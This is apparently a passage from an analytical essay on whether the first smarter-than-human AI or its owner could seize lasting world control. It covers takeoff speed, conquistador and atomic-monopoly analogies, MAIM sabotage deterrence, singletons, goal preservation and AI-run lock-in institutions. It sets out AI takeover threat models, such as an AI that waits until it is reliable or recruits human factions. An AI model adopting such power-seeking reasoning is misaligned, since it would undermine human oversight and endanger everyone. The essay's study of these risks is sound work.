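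One reply is that a better mind would need fewer experiments, as Claude Opus 5.5 did when it matched human experts with less than half the computing time. Suppose a project needs ten month-long experiments in sequence. Thinking a million times faster between experiments would save almost no time, but choosing them well enough to need only three would cut the project to three months. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI to produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade, though they accept that progress would be slower in fields with slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. Their forecast is much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor's but much slower than Yudkowsky's few days.

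The other reply is that an AI could direct people and machines that already exist. It could hire laboratories, rent factories or advise an army, and it might not need any new technology. Many of the delays Narayanan describes also protect people who want something safe and reliable. Doctors run long trials to avoid harming patients, but someone developing a weapon could skip the trials.

Kapoor and Narayanan accepted part of this in May 2026, when they wrote that an attacker doesn't have to go through slow organisational adoption to cause harm. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability and on how well society prepares. So even if they are right that economic change will be slow, that doesn't show that an AI or its owner could not seize power by force.

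Narayanan said in his keynote that their thesis holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. The 2025 guide had already conceded that such self-improvement would make the thesis more likely to be wrong. The argument for a decisive first arrival is about that case. Narayanan does not think self-improvement would automatically produce superintelligence, though, because a laboratory could automate the parts of AI research that are easy to check and still fall short on creativity.

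Unreliability could also hold back an AI that tried to take power. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability, which includes giving consistent results and knowing when an answer is wrong, improved by only five or ten percentage points. A 20-step plan whose steps each succeed 95 percent of the time succeeds as a whole only 36 percent of the time. A business can usually try again after a failure, but a failed takeover would warn everyone else. This is a good reason to doubt that current systems could take power, but a much weaker reason to doubt that an AI could do so if it knew its own weaknesses and could wait.

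### The atomic monopoly and the conquistadors

From 1945 to August 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. In those years the Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin for almost a year, then tested its own bomb. Washington had few bombs for much of that time, and it had little wish to start a war that would have exposed western Europe to the Soviet army. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed a preventive strike on the Soviet Union, but no American president attempted it.

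The US nuclear monopoly is good evidence that a large lead in one weapon does not give a country control of the world, at least if it is unwilling to fight for it. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence, which might supply many new weapons, find weaknesses in a rival's defences and plan the campaign. An AI lead could also end sooner. If AI made technological progress ten times faster, a monopoly that would have lasted four years might last about five months, leaving the leading country's politicians very little time to decide what to do with it.

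Kokotajlo, the forecaster who worked on leads in ideas and leads in time, draws the opposite lesson from conquests in the early sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés conquered the Aztec empire for Spain, Francisco Pizarro conquered the Inca empire after arriving in 1532 with 168 soldiers, and Afonso de Albuquerque seized key ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. All three had far fewer resources than the people they defeated. Kokotajlo concludes that an AI would not have to be stronger than the rest of the world combined, and that a moderate advantage in technology, strategy and diplomacy might be enough.

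Cortés won mainly by recruiting other people to fight for him. At the final assault on the Aztec capital in 1521, he had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, many of whom wanted to be rid of the Aztecs. Afterwards Spain broke its treaties with the allies and ruled them too. A comparable AI takeover would look more like a war between groups of people, in which one group's AI advisers ended up in charge, than like a war between humans and robots.

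Critics point out that smallpox killed many people in the Americas during the conquests. Kokotajlo replies that disease doesn't explain Albuquerque's success, and that even an empire that had lost nine-tenths of its strength would have been far stronger than a few hundred Spaniards. The second reply is doubtful, because a society that has lost nine-tenths of its people may also lose its chain of command and be unable to use its remaining strength. Albuquerque mostly took ports, which is much easier than conquering whole states. The technological gap in the Americas was also larger than Kokotajlo suggests, since the Aztecs and Incas had no horses, steel armour or guns.

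The cases refute the idea that taking over always requires more power than everyone else combined, but they don't show that it is easy. The Aztecs and Incas had no experience of such invaders and were divided among themselves. Japan was also far behind the Western powers when they forced it to open its ports in the 1850s, but its rulers could see what had happened elsewhere, and the country modernised quickly enough to stay independent. Much would depend on whether the leader's rivals recognised the danger and worked together in time.

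### Sabotage and deterrence

Dan Hendrycks (director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (who used to run Google) and Alexandr Wang (founder of the data company Scale AI) argue that a great power would not let a rival build a superintelligence. In their view, it could not trust the rival to use the system peacefully or keep it under control, so it would sabotage the project first. Knowing this, each side would hold back. They call the resulting balance "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

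Sabotage could range from spying and cyberattacks that quietly spoil a training run to missiles aimed at data centres. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) gives reasons to think sabotage would work. Data centres are too large and give off too much heat to be put underground easily, security at most AI laboratories is lax, and the supply of the best chips depends on a few fragile links. A country could protect its data centres, laboratories and chip supply, but only by spending time and money that it would otherwise put into the race.

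Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, doubts that the threat is credible. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He adds that spies could seldom tell reliably how far the other side had got, and that there is no obvious point at which to attack. He also thinks MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. Nuclear peace rested on each side's ability to strike back, so neither gained by attacking first, whereas MAIM depends on a readiness to attack first.

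The lack of a clear threshold is dangerous because the worse a government expects defeat to be, the weaker the evidence on which it would start a war. Suppose a government thinks its rival will achieve total dominance with probability *p*, that dominance would be *L* times as bad as the consequences of an attack, and that an attack would prevent that dominance with probability *s*. Attacking looks better than waiting when *p* × *s* × *L* is greater than 1. If *s* is ½, the government attacks once *p* passes 40 percent when *L* is 5, and once *p* passes 4 percent when *L* is 50.

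The belief that the first smarter-than-human intelligence would win everything can do harm even if it is false. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the expectation in the United States of an overwhelming and enduring first-mover advantage drives a dangerous race. Faster events would make the danger worse by leaving leaders less time to decide. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if history had run ten times faster, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer a Soviet ultimatum.

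Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race itself creates these tensions, with or without their proposal. They say the proposal adds a way to manage them, through graduated steps of sabotage, inspections, and talks about what each side would not tolerate. They give one example of what might be ruled out, a large fleet of AIs developing the next generation of AI with no people involved. They also argue that a vague limit can deter. The United States has never specified which cyberattacks it would answer with nuclear weapons, yet nobody has brought down its power grid. That is a reasonable point, although AI progress is not a single, visible event like an attack on a power grid.

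Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise another objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, they argue that a country would lose about as much by stopping its own AI programme as by having a rival destroy it, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat still pushes countries towards less alarming methods and makes them spend on protection. The objection is convincing if sabotage threatens all AI development, but less so if a country can keep most of its programme by giving up full automation.

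Whether a lead would give lasting control depends largely on how long the takeoff lasts. Another critic, David Abecassis, objected that self-improvement might lead from full automation to superintelligence in days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections it takes months to years. If it does take that long, sabotage might prevent lasting control without permanent damage, because a delay of a few months could be enough for a rival a few months behind to catch up.

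Mazarr thinks all this is less urgent because superintelligence will arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no one will gain complete dominance at a single moment. He proposes promises not to attack, better intelligence about the other side's progress, continued investment, and preparation for AI-related disasters. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, similarly argues that countries that don't reach advanced AI first could pull ahead later if they cope better with accidents and misuse. The uneven progress of 2026, with AI far ahead of people in mathematics and level with them in forecasting, is consistent with Mazarr's view so far. But an AI with uneven abilities could still be dominant in cyberattack or weapons design, which might be enough for complete dominance.

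### A world with one power at the top

A power that overcame its rivals could form what Bostrom calls a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A singleton could be a dictatorship, a democratic world government or a single AI, and it could be good or bad. Governments could also set one up by treaty, without conquest.

A singleton would have no outside rival, so it could not be conquered from outside as the Aztec empire was. Its control could still end if it split, made a catastrophic mistake or its goals gradually changed. If it had a constant annual chance *h* of collapsing, it would have an even chance of lasting about 0.69/*h* years, which is 69 years at 1 percent a year. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would need an annual risk below one in a million.

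Yudkowsky argues that a self-modifying mind would keep its goals, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill. The mind would judge any proposed change by its present goals, and changing those goals would usually make them less likely to be achieved. It would not need any special attachment to them. A mind that wanted only to make paper clips would refuse to give up that goal because it would then make fewer.

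However, the argument covers only changes that the mind chooses and understands. Gandhi knew what the pill would do, but a mind that consisted of a neural network might not know exactly what its own goals were or how to build a smarter successor that shared them. It would then face much the same problem that AI developers face now. Even if each rewrite had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of altering its goals, the chance that they would survive 1,000 rewrites would be about 37 percent. The mind could reduce this risk by testing each new version against the old one or by rewriting itself less often, but it would then improve more slowly. Unless it were already a singleton, a rival that took more risks might overtake it.

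Goals can also change without anyone rewriting them. Someone who wants to protect all persons may decide, after learning more, that animals or machines count as persons, and it is hard to say whether that is a new goal or a better understanding of the old one. A mind might also choose to change its goals because of what it already wants. Gandhi, for example, might have taken the pill if someone had credibly threatened to kill a thousand people unless he did. The argument makes it plausible that a mind that understands itself well would strongly tend to keep its goals, but it doesn't guarantee this.

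### Institutions that do not decay

In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman apply similar reasoning to institutions. They argue that advanced AI would make it technically possible to build an institution that pursued almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, but they do not say that anyone will build one.

The argument for lasting control starts from the reasons institutions fail now. Leaders die, and their successors want other things. Officials and soldiers disobey. Later generations reinterpret the founding documents. AI could in principle remove each of these causes. An AI does not age, and its operators can copy it exactly. AI officials and police that shared the institution's values would not revolt. If a dispute arose about what the founders meant, the institution could start up a stored copy of an AI that understood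 their intentions in detail and ask it.

The stored values would also have to survive accidental damage, and digital storage is very reliable. Suppose an institution keeps several copies of its values, each with an independent 1 percent chance of corruption in any year, and at the end of each year corrects all the copies to match the majority.

| Copies | Chance per year that most are corrupt |
|---|---|
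| 1 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 11 | 1 in 2.3 billion |

With ten extra copies, a record that would probably be lost within a century would probably outlast life on Earth. No constitution or holy book has had this kind of protection, because its human readers change even when the text stays the same.

This calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, but a single design flaw, or one hacker with access to all of them, could corrupt every copy in the same year. If that had a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, then however many copies it kept, the institution would have an even chance of lasting about 7,000 years, which is still longer than any government has lasted.

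An institution also has to deal with events its founders never imagined. If its AIs learn from experience, their values may shift, and if it keeps resetting them to their original state, they may not understand the world they govern. Asking a stored copy of an original AI helps only if someone can explain the new situation to it without influencing its answer. The institution's first AIs would also need to have the intended values, because the same techniques would preserve any mistake the founders made.

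Holden Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century in history, partly because societies could become stable for billions of years. He considers that idea one of the weakest parts of his case, and in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* he describes his discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy". Forecasts over such long periods deserve this caution, since nobody has experience of an institution run by AI. But the argument that the first smarter-than-human intelligence would be decisive doesn't depend on stability lasting billions of years. An institution that kept control for a few centuries could determine who settled other planets or which kinds of mind anyone was allowed to build.

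### Enhanced people in power

Almost none of these reasons for stability apply to people with implants or improved genes. They could not inspect their own goals and protect them from change, the way Yudkowsky imagines an AI would. Like other people, they would change their minds through argument, experience, illness and old age, and nobody could restore them from a backup.

They would also die. If each new ruler has an 80 percent chance of continuing the founder's main policies, those policies have about an 11 percent chance of surviving ten successions, or 250 years at 25 years a reign. The Catholic Church has lasted far longer under ordinary humans, but it has changed its teaching on matters such as lending at interest and religious freedom, and it has never controlled the world.

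A group of enhanced people would probably disagree among themselves, as very intelligent people already do about politics and religion. Even people who agree on everything can compete for the same job. Copies of one AI could begin with identical goals, but enhanced children would have different genes and upbringings, and some would reject what their parents wanted.

Enhanced rulers could try to build AI systems to enforce their wishes after their deaths. The stability would then come from the AI, and the rulers would have to give it the right goals while they were alive. Drugs that greatly slowed ageing would make successions rarer, but a ruler who lived for 300 years would also have much more time to change his mind.
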